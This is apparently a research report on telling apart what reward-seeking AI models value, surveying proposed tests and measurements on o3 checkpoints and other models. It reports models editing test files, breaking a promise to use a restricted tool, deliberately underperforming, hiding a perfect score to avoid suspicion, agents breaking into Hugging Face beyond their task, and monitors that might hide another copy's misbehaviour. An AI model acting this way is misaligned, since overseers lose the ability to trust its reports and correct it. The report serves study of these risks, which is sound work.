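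The table gives predictions for six cases. Each column assumes a model that cares about only one target, believes what it is told and knows what would result from each choice.

| Case | The score | The grader's verdict | The rater's approval | Informed approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model likes triple spaces and people dislike them | Adds them | Adds them | Leaves them out | Leaves them out | Tried with similar quirks |
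| A plain answer pleases the rater, who grades directly, but a bug turns high ratings into low scores and low ratings into high ones | Gives a rude answer | Gives the plain answer | Gives the plain answer | Gives the plain answer | Proposal |
| The rater will never find the refund fault, and admitting it would lower the rating | Hides it | Hides it | Hides it | Admits it | Partly tried |
| The rater will find the fault a week after rating the program | Hides it | Hides it | Hides it if only the first reaction counts; may admit it if later approval counts too | Admits it | Proposal |
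| The developer offers to enter the maximum score for a blank page | Accepts | Declines | Declines | Declines | Partly tried |
| No person or grader will ever read the output | Has no reason to take care | Takes care only if it values the verdict a grader would give | Has no reason to take care | Takes care | Partly tried |

Only two cells have a check on models whose aims were known. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please graders and another to please users, who stand in for raters here. They then tested both models on cases where graders and users preferred different things, and the test worked better for the first model. In the partly tried rows, researchers have run a similar test or changed only part of the case. Shapira and colleagues, for example, told models that the user wouldn't see an answer but a private grader would. Liang's group collected ratings after the outcome,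 but used them to train a model rather than to find out what it valued.

### Honest tests

In an essay on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research, Mallen describes what he calls an honest test. The developer truthfully offers a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, then watches whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model can work out that maximizing its reward might stop the developer from releasing it. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should do it anyway, while a model that wants to be in use after release should decline.

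How the model uses this control also matters. Mallen counts the score that a reward model would assign as a kind of reward, so accepting the offer doesn't by itself show whether the model values the score or the verdict. A model that valued either one might install a more lenient judge, but only a model that valued the score would have reason to overwrite the stored number. Anthropic has noted that models that alter their own reward don't always tell the user and sometimes try to hide it. Once the score is final, a model that valued only the score would gain nothing by hiding what it did, so concealment then would suggest another motive.

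A refusal is hard to interpret because the model may doubt the offer. Suppose that accepting brings a score of 1 if the offer is genuine and 0 if it is a trap, while ordinary work brings 0.8. If the model thinks the offer is genuine with probability $c$, it should accept only when

$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c) \cdot 0 > 0.8.$$

A score-seeker that puts the probability at 70% will therefore decline, just like a model with no interest in the score.

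This makes an acceptance stronger evidence than a refusal. Suppose researchers initially see a 20% chance that a model values the score. They expect such a model to accept 60% of the time and any other model 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance raises the 20% to 75%, and a refusal lowers it to about 10%. But if disbelief would make even a score-seeker accept only 10% of the time, a refusal lowers it only to 19%.

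Researchers could also measure how much a model wants something. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes offering the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 90% chance of the easily provided thing it wants most and a 10% chance of a neutral outcome. Researchers adjust the payment until the model is indifferent. If the model values a high recorded score as much as a 90% chance of that thing, and a rater's sincere thanks only as much as a 10% chance, the score matters about nine times as much to it. The method works only for wants that developers can satisfy separately on each task. They couldn't honestly repeat it with a model that wanted its weights stored permanently, because they would ultimately either store the weights or not.

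A model that grades its own work can give itself the maximum score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) warns that models gain potential control over their reward as developers rely more on self-evaluation. Researchers could have a model grade the same useless answer twice, once when the grade counts as its reward and once when it doesn't. A high grade only when it counts would suggest that the model values the score, while high grades in both cases could just be overconfidence.

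### Disclosure tests

In a disclosure test, the model knows something that would lower its rating and chooses whether to mention it. Researchers could use the refund fault for this test if they first confirm that the model has noticed it. If the model hides the fault, informed approval was not its main concern, but any of the other three targets could explain why it did so. If it admits the fault, it might value informed approval, follow a rule of honesty or expect the admission to please the rater.

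Having the model write two notes to the rater, one read before rating and one read after the score is final, would separate more of the targets. A model that valued the score or the verdict would leave the fault in its work out of the first note and have no preference about whether the second mentioned it. A model that valued the rater's approval would tend to leave the fault out of both notes, and one that valued informed approval would have no reason to hide it in either.

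*Making deals with AIs* describes a disclosure test in which the prompt promises to compensate any model that reports its own misalignment, from a total pool of $100. The experimenters chose quick payment because a model can trust it more easily than a promise about the distant future. But the money gives a well-behaved model a reason to confess falsely, so researchers would need other evidence that a confession was true.

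Sheshadri and colleagues ran something close to a disclosure test when they questioned their replication of the auditing study's model. The invented documents claimed that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit flaws in RLHF. Before concealment training, the model admitted such flaws anyway, and in one published reply it mentioned the penalty while doing so. A model that always put the grader's verdict first would not have admitted them. This model's aim may have been narrower than pleasing reward models, or its habit of answering direct questions may sometimes have outweighed that aim.

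### Quirk tests

In a quirk test, researchers give an AI a request that conflicts with a known bias of a reward model. For example, a user might ask for single spaces when the AI knows that the reward model scores three higher. Using three spaces suggests that the AI values the score or the verdict, while using one suggests that it values the rater's approval or informed approval, unless it didn't consider the quirk.

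Training must never have rewarded the quirk, or the model could be using triple spaces out of habit. The auditing study held back some of its biases for this reason. Researchers should also swap the preferences in half the trials, so that the grader favors single spaces and the user wants three. Without the swap, a model that always used single spaces would look like one that obeyed users.

A rule that subtracts any bonus the judge gives for triple spaces would separate the score from the verdict, as a length penalty would. Separating the rater's approval from informed approval would require a quirk that people like until they learn more, such as invented details that make an answer more convincing.

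An easier version to run puts the conflict in the prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the user wants an even number, but a line of metadata offers a reward for an odd one. The researchers also renamed the reward field to check whether the model would follow any conspicuous hint. A model that wants a good mark should follow the hint when the field is called "score" or "grade", but not when it is called "cost" or "loss".

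### Altering what the model represents

Researchers can also look for a target inside the model, but finding a feature that is active at the right moments isn't enough to identify one. Sheshadri and colleagues linked an internal feature to bias exploitation but didn't test whether changing it would change their model's behaviour. In the original Llama model, the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text.

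In a stronger experiment, researchers would first identify how the model represents the recorded number, the judge's verdict, the rater's reaction and a better-informed rater's reaction. They would then alter one representation at a time while the model worked on a case from the table. If the model stopped adding triple spaces when they suppressed its representation of the judge's verdict, but not when they suppressed its representation of the rater's reaction, then the expected verdict was probably guiding its choice. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, in which steering a model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour.

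Even this wouldn't show that the model values the verdict for its own sake, because a model that wants to avoid retraining also has to predict the judge's verdict. If nothing changes, the researchers may have altered the wrong representation, or the model may have several that do the same job. The alteration might also disturb more than they intended. Højmark and colleagues raise this problem for their own method, which produces a new model even though the conclusions are supposed to be about the original.

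Researchers could use the same approach to test for Fodor's asymmetric dependence, by changing the model's belief that the judge agrees with raters.

### Disbelief

A model has good reason to doubt an honest offer because, as Mallen points out, developers could interrupt the model as soon as it did something undesirable and train against that behaviour. Disbelief can also make a model more willing to disobey. In a variant of the odd-number test in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt said that a human would review the model's reasoning if it disobeyed the user. The model sometimes reasoned that this warning was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to check.

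Developers could build trust by keeping their promises even in experiments. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* recommends that they always describe rewards truthfully, at least in one trusted section of the prompt. Models that keep learning during use would probably find out if developers lied in that section, even after training. But even a model that trusts its developers might deny wanting reward, because it expects them to disapprove and give it less power if it admits this. That makes it hard to interpret two informal trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied wanting reward.

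A model can also accept a claim without acting on it. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models could state a newly taught fact when asked but often didn't use it in a task. The researchers therefore require a new belief to change what the model does, not only what it can recall. They also searched about 80,000 responses for signs that models thought the taught facts were planted. They found one, but the search could detect only doubts that a model had written down.

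### Recognising the test

A prompt that makes a model choose between a grader and a user can look like a test, and the model may then choose whatever it thinks the tester wants. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Anyone who saw only the answer would have concluded that it cared about users. In another example, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with the developer.

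To check that a prompt-based test could work in principle, Højmark and colleagues instructed models to favour one party above all others, and the test correctly identified that party. With ordinary instructions, the results were less stable. The size of the effect depended on which part of the prompt stated the conflict, and for one model a short prefix hinting at a hidden task reversed its direction. The researchers expect this problem to grow as models get better at recognising tests. Their main method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, teaches the model the conflicting preferences beforehand, so the prompt doesn't have to mention them.

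### Inferring one party's wishes from another's

Teaching a model only what the grader likes is not enough to tell the targets apart, as OpenAI also notes in its summary of this work. A model that wants to please users might assume that they like the same things as the grader. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model learned from invented documents that a certain coding style was preferred under EU law, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Someone looking only at its code would have thought it cared about EU law.

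The remedy is to tell the model what each party prefers and make those preferences conflict. This is harder when the two parties are a rater and a better-informed version of that rater, because what people like now is evidence of what they would like if they knew more. A model told that raters enjoy confident answers may reasonably assume that informed raters would too. Researchers therefore have to specify what the rater doesn't know and how learning it would change the rater's mind.

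### Means that look like ends

Carlsmith's two employees want good reviews for different reasons. An employer could tell them apart by offering a glowing review that would stay in a drawer and not affect their pay. Similarly, a model that valued a good verdict for its own sake should still want one from a grader whose output nobody uses, while a model that wanted good verdicts only to avoid retraining should lose interest if it believed that nobody used them.

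Honest tests separate wanting reward as a means from wanting it as an end in the opposite way, by making the pursuit of reward harmful to a model's longer-term plans. Participants in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about how harmful it has to be. One thought that a model hoping to keep its influence would be foolish to follow such an obvious hint, so a model that followed it was probably close to wanting reward itself. Another replied that the model could reasonably expect developers not to carry out expensive retraining over a wrong number in a toy task. The reply is persuasive for trivial tasks, where misbehaving poses almost no risk to a schemer's plans. Accepting the reward would be stronger evidence that a model wants it as an end if the developer had credibly said that accepting it would lead to retraining.

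### Training against the test

If a model takes the reward in an honest test, developers might train it not to. Mallen warns that the model could learn to disbelieve such offers, or that training could favour a model that wants to stay in use and hides its motives so that it will. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, concealment training reduced confessions to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret, but the model still exploited the biases about as often as before.

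Keeping a test out of training helps, but developers can still use the results to choose between models. Suppose a model with a particular flaw passes by luck one time in ten. If developers test ten flawed versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

A developer who keeps changing a model until it passes a test could easily release a flawed model with a good result. A separate test used only on the final version would be more informative, especially if the developer also reported how many earlier versions had failed.

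## What measurements of recent models show

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used their contrastive method to measure whose wishes several recent models follow. In their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they argue that prompts can sometimes reveal reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably.

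### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers started with three choices of style that don't affect whether a program works. The first was between building a Python list with a comprehension, which takes one line, and with a for-loop, which takes several. The other two were between single and double quotation marks, and between handling errors and letting the program fail.

They then invented news articles, memos and other documents about who prefers which style. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. Each set had about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents described what each party liked but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so a model couldn't learn the style by imitation.

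Both copies then wrote programs. Let $p$ be how often the first copy, which had learned that the grader wanted comprehensions, used them. Let $q$ be how often the second copy, which had learned that users wanted them, did so. The measure is the gap in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive gap means the grader's wishes had more influence. The logarithm gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4, but a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5.

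If the documents increased the use of comprehensions just by mentioning them, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. Documents about only one party can't rule out this effect. They also led models to infer one party's wishes from another's, as in the EU law example, so each model's style changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

A gap of zero is harder to interpret because the model might care equally about both parties, care about neither, or fail to recall the documents while it works.

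### Models with a known aim

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the original model to favour that party and kept the cases in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as though it wanted to please that party for its own sake, and trained it on the result.

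On short Python tasks, the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when these preferences were reversed. The other two models also followed the preferences of the party each was meant to please on these tasks. But on the three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader's preferences.

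The researchers blame that model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and it tended to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The user-pleasing model was also the least thoroughly trained in its aim. When asked directly, it named users as its priority on 82% of questions, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader on 99%. The user-pleasing model's choices still favoured users more than the original's did on all four sets of tasks.

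The method was therefore more reliable at detecting the change in this model than at identifying the model's aim. A small gap in favour of the grader is weak evidence that an unfamiliar model puts the grader first, because a model trained to please users can show one too. A gap that grows from earlier to later versions of the same model is better evidence, because if the documents about graders were more convincing than the others, that would affect all the versions alike.

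### A growing gap during o3's training

The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are versions saved at different points in training. All four come from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that they expected to matter little to the model.

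Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew. The gaps among those three changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's advantage was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Tasks | Against users | Against OpenAI's leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
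| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises with tools | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The increase was therefore clear on average but not on every kind of work. On the ethical dilemmas, the weight given to the grader relative to users probably fell. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that some tasks may bring the documents to mind less often. The other ten sets put a small coding job inside a situation such as a request to falsify a report, and the probability was above 0.95 in 20 of their 30 comparisons.

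Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, which could by itself enlarge the gap. To test this, the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew against all three parties, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this check relied on few early responses, since at most 1.1% qualified on any of the ten added sets. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase either.

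Another possible explanation is that a model that becomes a better programmer thinks of graders more readily than of users whenever it thinks about code. The growth on tasks about falsified reports and other dilemmas makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers propose comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is also closely tied to coding, but haven't yet done so.

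### Breaking a promise

Choosing a comprehension to please a grader harms nobody, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while the leadership demanded honesty. In others, their positions were reversed.

The model then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

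| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the gap in log-odds is $\ln(0.87/0.13) - \ln(0.09/0.91) \approx 1.9 + 2.3 = 4.2$. Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, but only by about 2 early on.

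Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise even though OpenAI's leadership apparently wanted the task finished, so the same concern for the grader could make it honest or dishonest.

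In one published response, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if it stopped, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The documents described situations much like this one, which may have made the connection unusually easy. But a separate test, in which the model could falsify a report to avoid a penalty, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

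These results are evidence against the late checkpoint mainly seeking informed approval, since a supervisor who learned about the broken promise would probably object. They are consistent with the checkpoint mainly seeking either the score or the grader's verdict.

### Models that had learned to hack

Redwood Research supplied two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, that it had trained to pass unit tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these two models and the original models the same documents about graders and other parties.

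On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models seem to have learned a broader interest in what graders reward. Before this measurement, Redwood had judged that the gpt-oss model had learned to seek reward more strongly than the Kimi model.

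The evidence from Kimi is weaker, partly because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company. On the promise task, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative, partly because it almost never used one of the styles. Each figure also comes from a single training run per condition. When the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, with partly different documents, the rates varied by up to 6 points.

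Editing a test file makes a faulty program pass by changing the grader, so these models might value a pass from whatever grader is in place. But the style test can't confirm this, because a model that valued the score would also follow the grader's taste.

### Which targets the documents kept apart

The "grader" in the documents was an automated process that scored code during training. Some documents described its criteria for good code, and others described higher scores or pass rates. A model would have learned to write comprehensions whether it valued a favourable judgement or a high number.

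None of the parties were human raters. The "users" were the worldwide community of developers who work with coding assistants, and the "leadership" set policy but didn't rate answers. The results are therefore evidence that the o3 checkpoint's main aim wasn't to please users or the developer, but they provide little evidence about whether it wanted a rater to think well of its work. They also don't show whether it wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being changed.

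Researchers could answer some of these questions with different documents. One set could describe human raters who prefer loops and a reward model that has come to prefer comprehensions, which would separate the rater's approval from the grader's verdict. Another could separate the verdict from the score by describing a judge that prefers comprehensions and training software that subtracts points for them before updating the model. Researchers would first need to check that models can distinguish these targets, perhaps by training a separate model to pursue each target.

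### Reasoning about oversight

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied the same stretch of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming even if it thinks a real user is asking, not a tester.

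On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests. On hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming as a whole increased on both, including in settings where the model's reasoning did not get longer.

The model's wording is weak evidence about whether it valued the score or the verdict. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and sometimes referred to oversight as "watchers" or a "scoreboard". In one response it wrote, "we only care about grade for this conversation". That sounds like Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker, but the model's words may not have referred to any particular part of the process.

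Later training, which included safety training, had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late in ability training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported |
| Answering questions when high scores block release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

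The large fall on the log test may have happened because the model learned to be honest for good reasons, or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

The last row is evidence that the score isn't the only target. The misaligned action there was to answer questions badly on purpose, which lowers the apparent score. The researchers think the released o3 did this at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its release or its abilities. When they changed the prompt so that low scores blocked release, reasoning about being evaluated no longer increased much during training. A model that cared only about its score would have no reason to lose points to be used later. But o3 might have guessed that the real grader rewarded underperformance, so the result doesn't establish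 a longer-term aim.

Although the model thought about oversight, the researchers also found no sign that it had taken on a villainous character, and successful reward hacking remained very rare during this stage of training. In samples of real use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

### An offer of reward for disobedience

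In the odd-number test, where metadata offers a reward for disobeying the user, the late o3 checkpoint acted on the offer more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It did so even when the offer was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, and the model had to decode it by reasoning alone.

The model's choices depended sensibly on the name of the reward field, which suggests that the field's meaning influenced them and that the offer didn't work simply because it stood out. Confusion about the user's wishes doesn't fully explain the choices either, because the late checkpoint still took the offer in some runs after being told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned.

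This is evidence that the model values the score or the grader's verdict over a user's approval. It doesn't clearly separate the score from the verdict, because the metadata presented a grader's preference and a number together. Following the offer despite a threat of human review also seems to be evidence that the model doesn't value the rater's approval, but this evidence is weaker when the model has decided that nobody will carry out the review.

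The early and late checkpoints differed less on other tests of this kind. Across a wider set of prompts, Højmark and colleagues found that both checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of responses and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one published example of such an action, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added unrelated code because the script checked for it.

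### Grader awareness in other recent models

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes early versions that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal state also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

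The system card for Claude Fable 5 adds evidence that such awareness affects behaviour. The model represented easily exploited training environments differently from secure ones, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of its success depended on that representation. But a model that valued the user's approval might also rely on a representation of the grader if graders' verdicts usually indicated what users want.

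A case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview better fits a model that values looking good to people. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that valued the score could have done the same to avoid the risk of getting zero. If the worse solution earned 0.9 instead of 1, it would be the better choice whenever a perfect one had more than a 10% chance of being scored zero.

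METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In one of METR's standard set-ups, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is evidence that the agents were interested in the grader, and they went far beyond their task to learn about it. But it doesn't show whether they valued the score, the verdict or something that depends on either, such as their future use, because knowing how the scorer works would be useful in each case.

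### Fixed habits and flexible aims

Many of the odd behaviours that users notice don't look like the pursuit of anyone's approval. One sceptic distinguishes habits fixed by training from flexible attempts to earn reward, which change when the model learns something relevant. Claude Fable 5 keeps using its stock phrases even when a user has convinced it that they annoy the user and it can explain exactly why, whereas a model that wanted this user's approval would stop.

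This sceptic accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, and counts the contrastive study as evidence of it, but disagrees about how far that finding extends. In ordinary design discussions and coding, the sceptic has almost never seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, though the same model cheated often in METR's tests. The sceptic's explanation is that models have learned to recognise tasks that look graded and pursue reward mainly in those tasks. That would fit a target that varies with context better than it would fit a single target.

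Other users report frequent cheating in everyday coding, especially on difficult tasks that run for hours without supervision. Length, difficulty and the lack of supervision could therefore explain some of the difference. The sceptic describes an informal comparison that keeps the task the same. Claude exploited gaps in a judge's criteria when it received a running score from the judge, but came much closer to what the user wanted when it received the same criteria as guidance, with no score. Nobody has studied this systematically, but the experiment would be easy to run with many tasks and models.

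### When thinking about the grader is reasonable

Some critics also object to the definition of metagaming. A model has to infer from the text alone who wrote it and what they want, so when someone obviously plans to mark a task, thinking about the marking may be part of understanding the request. A model asked for the order-totalling program, for example, might look for the tests to learn whether the shop wants refunds included. Counting such thoughts as metagaming would then make an increase in ordinary competence look like a growing interest in reward.

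Schoen and Nitishinskaya anticipate some of this objection, calling metagaming broadly useful and harmless in itself. The objection has less force against the contrastive study, which measures whose preference the model follows rather than how often it mentions a grader, but it still has some. A model might write comprehensions because it takes the grader's criteria as the best available description of the task. The documents stated that users in general wanted something else, but the person who set the task had expressed no preference.

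The promise experiment is harder to explain in this way, because the model recalled that its developer would object, but it still doesn't show why the grader mattered. A researcher who studied o3's metagaming has said that colleagues often described the late checkpoint as simply seeking reward within the episode, and therefore as less worrying. The researcher thinks nobody can tell whether this is right, because a model that wants reward as a means to something else would think about it just as often. Asking the model didn't settle it either, since nearly any question touching on reward led to long, tangled guesses about what the questioner wanted it to believe.

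## How each target behaves when nobody is grading

Suppose a shop's AI assistant, working overnight, finds that the order program it wrote last month ignores refunds. It has good reason to think nobody will read its logs, rate its work or use the session for training. If the assistant valued the score or the rater's approval, that target might give it no reason to choose one action over another.

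A model counts as ungraded here only if it thinks nothing could still reward, correct or restrict it. Releasing a model doesn't guarantee this, because developers may use its conversations with users for later training, and a monitor may be watching. Researchers have rarely been able to create a situation in which a model is sure that it is ungraded, so most of their claims about this case rest on argument rather than experiments.

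### A score-seeker with no score

In his essay on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research, Mallen says it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do after release, but he describes two possibilities. A "conditioning" model acts as if it is in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't, and imagines the most likely way it could still be in training. A "non-conditioning" model cares less about reward as training seems less likely, so its other motives gain influence.

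Suppose hiding the refund fault would raise the assistant's expected score by 0.14 if the session were part of training, and the assistant dislikes deceiving the shop owner as much as it would dislike losing 0.05. If it thinks training has probability $p$, a non-conditioning model hides the fault when

$$0.14\,p > 0.05, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.36.$$

A conditioning model hides it whatever $p$ is. The two differ only because the assistant has a second motive. If it cared only about the score, even a one-in-a-million chance of training would determine its choice.

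Training may favour conditioning, because a non-conditioning model that mistakes training for real use may put in less effort and lose reward. But training can only correct mistakes the model makes. If the model never puts the probability that it is being trained below 0.5 during training, it never loses reward for what it would do at 0.1.

### Imagined graders and absent people

A model that values the verdict a grader would give can keep working for an imagined grader. The researcher Alex Meinke suggests that a reward-seeker in an unfamiliar situation might behave very badly, or might behave perfectly well if it acts on what a good reward model would reward there. Its behavior depends largely on which grader it imagines. If it imagines the reward model from its training, it may keep putting triple spaces in text for readers who dislike them. If it imagines a test script with no refund test,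 it has no reason to repair the order program.

The rater's approval requires an actual person. Oesterheld (2019) models an approval-directed agent as paired with an overseer who scores each action after the agent has chosen it. Without the overseer, the agent would have nothing to maximise. A model that values the rater's approval would seldom be entirely without someone to please, since users read most of what a chat assistant writes. Overnight, it might work on whatever the owner will notice in the morning, or send a cheerful progress report that nobody asked for. It would repair the fault only if it expected someone to find out about the fault or the repair.

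A model that values informed approval still repairs the fault, because informed approval doesn't depend on anyone looking. But the model no longer gets feedback. If it has misjudged the owner, who would rather leave the program alone until the sale is over, nobody is there to correct it.

### How far the aim reaches

A model that wants reward only on the current episode can still be dangerous if the episode is long. An episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. If developers reward a model separately for doing a task and for admitting its mistakes afterwards, one conversation contains two episodes. Many conversations can also form one episode if they contribute to a single reward.

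Mallen thinks a model rewarded after one small job would probably have too little time to take control from people, but a model that treated its entire use after release as one episode might have enough. Redwood Research suggests giving such models smaller jobs, each with its own reward, instead of a job as large as advancing the frontier of AI, but the separate workers would then cooperate less well.

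A model might also want reward beyond the current episode, for example for every copy with the same weights. Writing about AI often describes all copies of a model as one individual, and developers train a single character into them, so a model may start out thinking of itself this way. A model with this broader aim can earn less reward when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats on a task and can earn reward in a separate episode by confessing. If it cares about future episodes, it may give up that reward and keep quiet so that developers don't fix the loophole. Much current training seems to lack this kind of interaction, so the broader aim could survive by chance. It could also survive because the model hides it to avoid being changed.

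Among three kinds of reward-seeker that developers might soon produce, one researcher tentatively assigns 55% to the kind that cares only about the current episode, 25% to the kind that cares about more than that and hides it during training, and 20% to the kind that cares about more than that without hiding it.

The difference matters when one copy of a model monitors another. A monitor that seeks reward only for its own episode would report the other copy's misbehaviour, at least until it became too subtle for developers to recognise, whereas a monitor that seeks reward for all copies would have a reason to hide the misbehaviour.

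The approval a model wants can be narrow or broad. It might want one rater to like one answer, or want everyone who uses it to think well of it. The second wish would give it a reason to protect its reputation, perhaps by not telling one shop that uses it about a fault that affects a hundred others.

### Satisfying the aim cheaply

In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes that developers give a model what it wants when this takes almost no resources. He compares such wants to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can lead almost anyone to steal if they have no other way to eat. If a model wanted high scores, developers could give it one for every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. Even if a model wanted its weights updated, they could update a copy that nobody uses, provided the model didn't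 mind which copy did the important work.

Suppose the model values the promised payment as much as a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most. If it thinks the promise will be kept with probability $c$, it gains by seizing that thing only when its chance of success is above $0.99c$. A model that is 95% sure of payment would need about a 94% chance of success, while one that is only 50% sure would need about a 50% chance. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the model trusting the promise.

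Satisfying a model's desire for a high score might also improve its work. If the model wants to help too, it could then give more attention to helping.

This is possible because the model is easy to satisfy, which would also help anyone else who wanted to influence it. An adversary could promise it reward for turning against its developers. The model might not even need to receive the promise, because it might act on a guess about who will later have the power to reward it. Redwood Research considers whether developers could use this tendency themselves, by promising later rewards based on the judgement of a far more capable AI. But this could give the model a reason to try to make that AI share the model's goals.

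The most serious objection to the proposal is that a model may have ambitious aims that it doesn't reveal. In Mallen's example, satisfying the easily satisfied 90% of a model's motives leaves the ambitious 10% to drive its behaviour, although the other 90% would still give it a reason to avoid getting caught and losing what the developers provide. A satisfied model might also put in less effort and give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Further training could restore the effort, but it might also make the model harder to satisfy. Developers would also lose some of the visible misbehaviour that alerts them to a problem. Mallen himself doesn't expect the method to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than people.

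*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes a first test. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI that wants a score of 1 on each task and stops caring about the score once it is guaranteed. They added 200 examples in which PRISM-4 has no guarantee and decides to cheat. The model then went through reinforcement learning on programming problems that each had one wrong test, so only cheating earned reward. After this training, when the prompt guaranteed its score, the model cheated about 10% of the time on ten new problems, compared with about 100% when the 200 examples were left out of training.

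The result shows that promising a score can suppress cheating that training has rewarded, but the researchers had given the model the motive themselves. The examples also used the same kind of cheating that the reinforcement learning rewarded. Without a guarantee, the model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks. It may have learned to treat the guarantee as a signal not to cheat rather than as something that satisfied a want.

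PRISM-4's "score" is close to what this report calls the grader's verdict. The documents compare the AI to a student who takes pride in meeting the teacher's standards, even if the teacher records the wrong grade.

### What removing visible reward-seeking may leave

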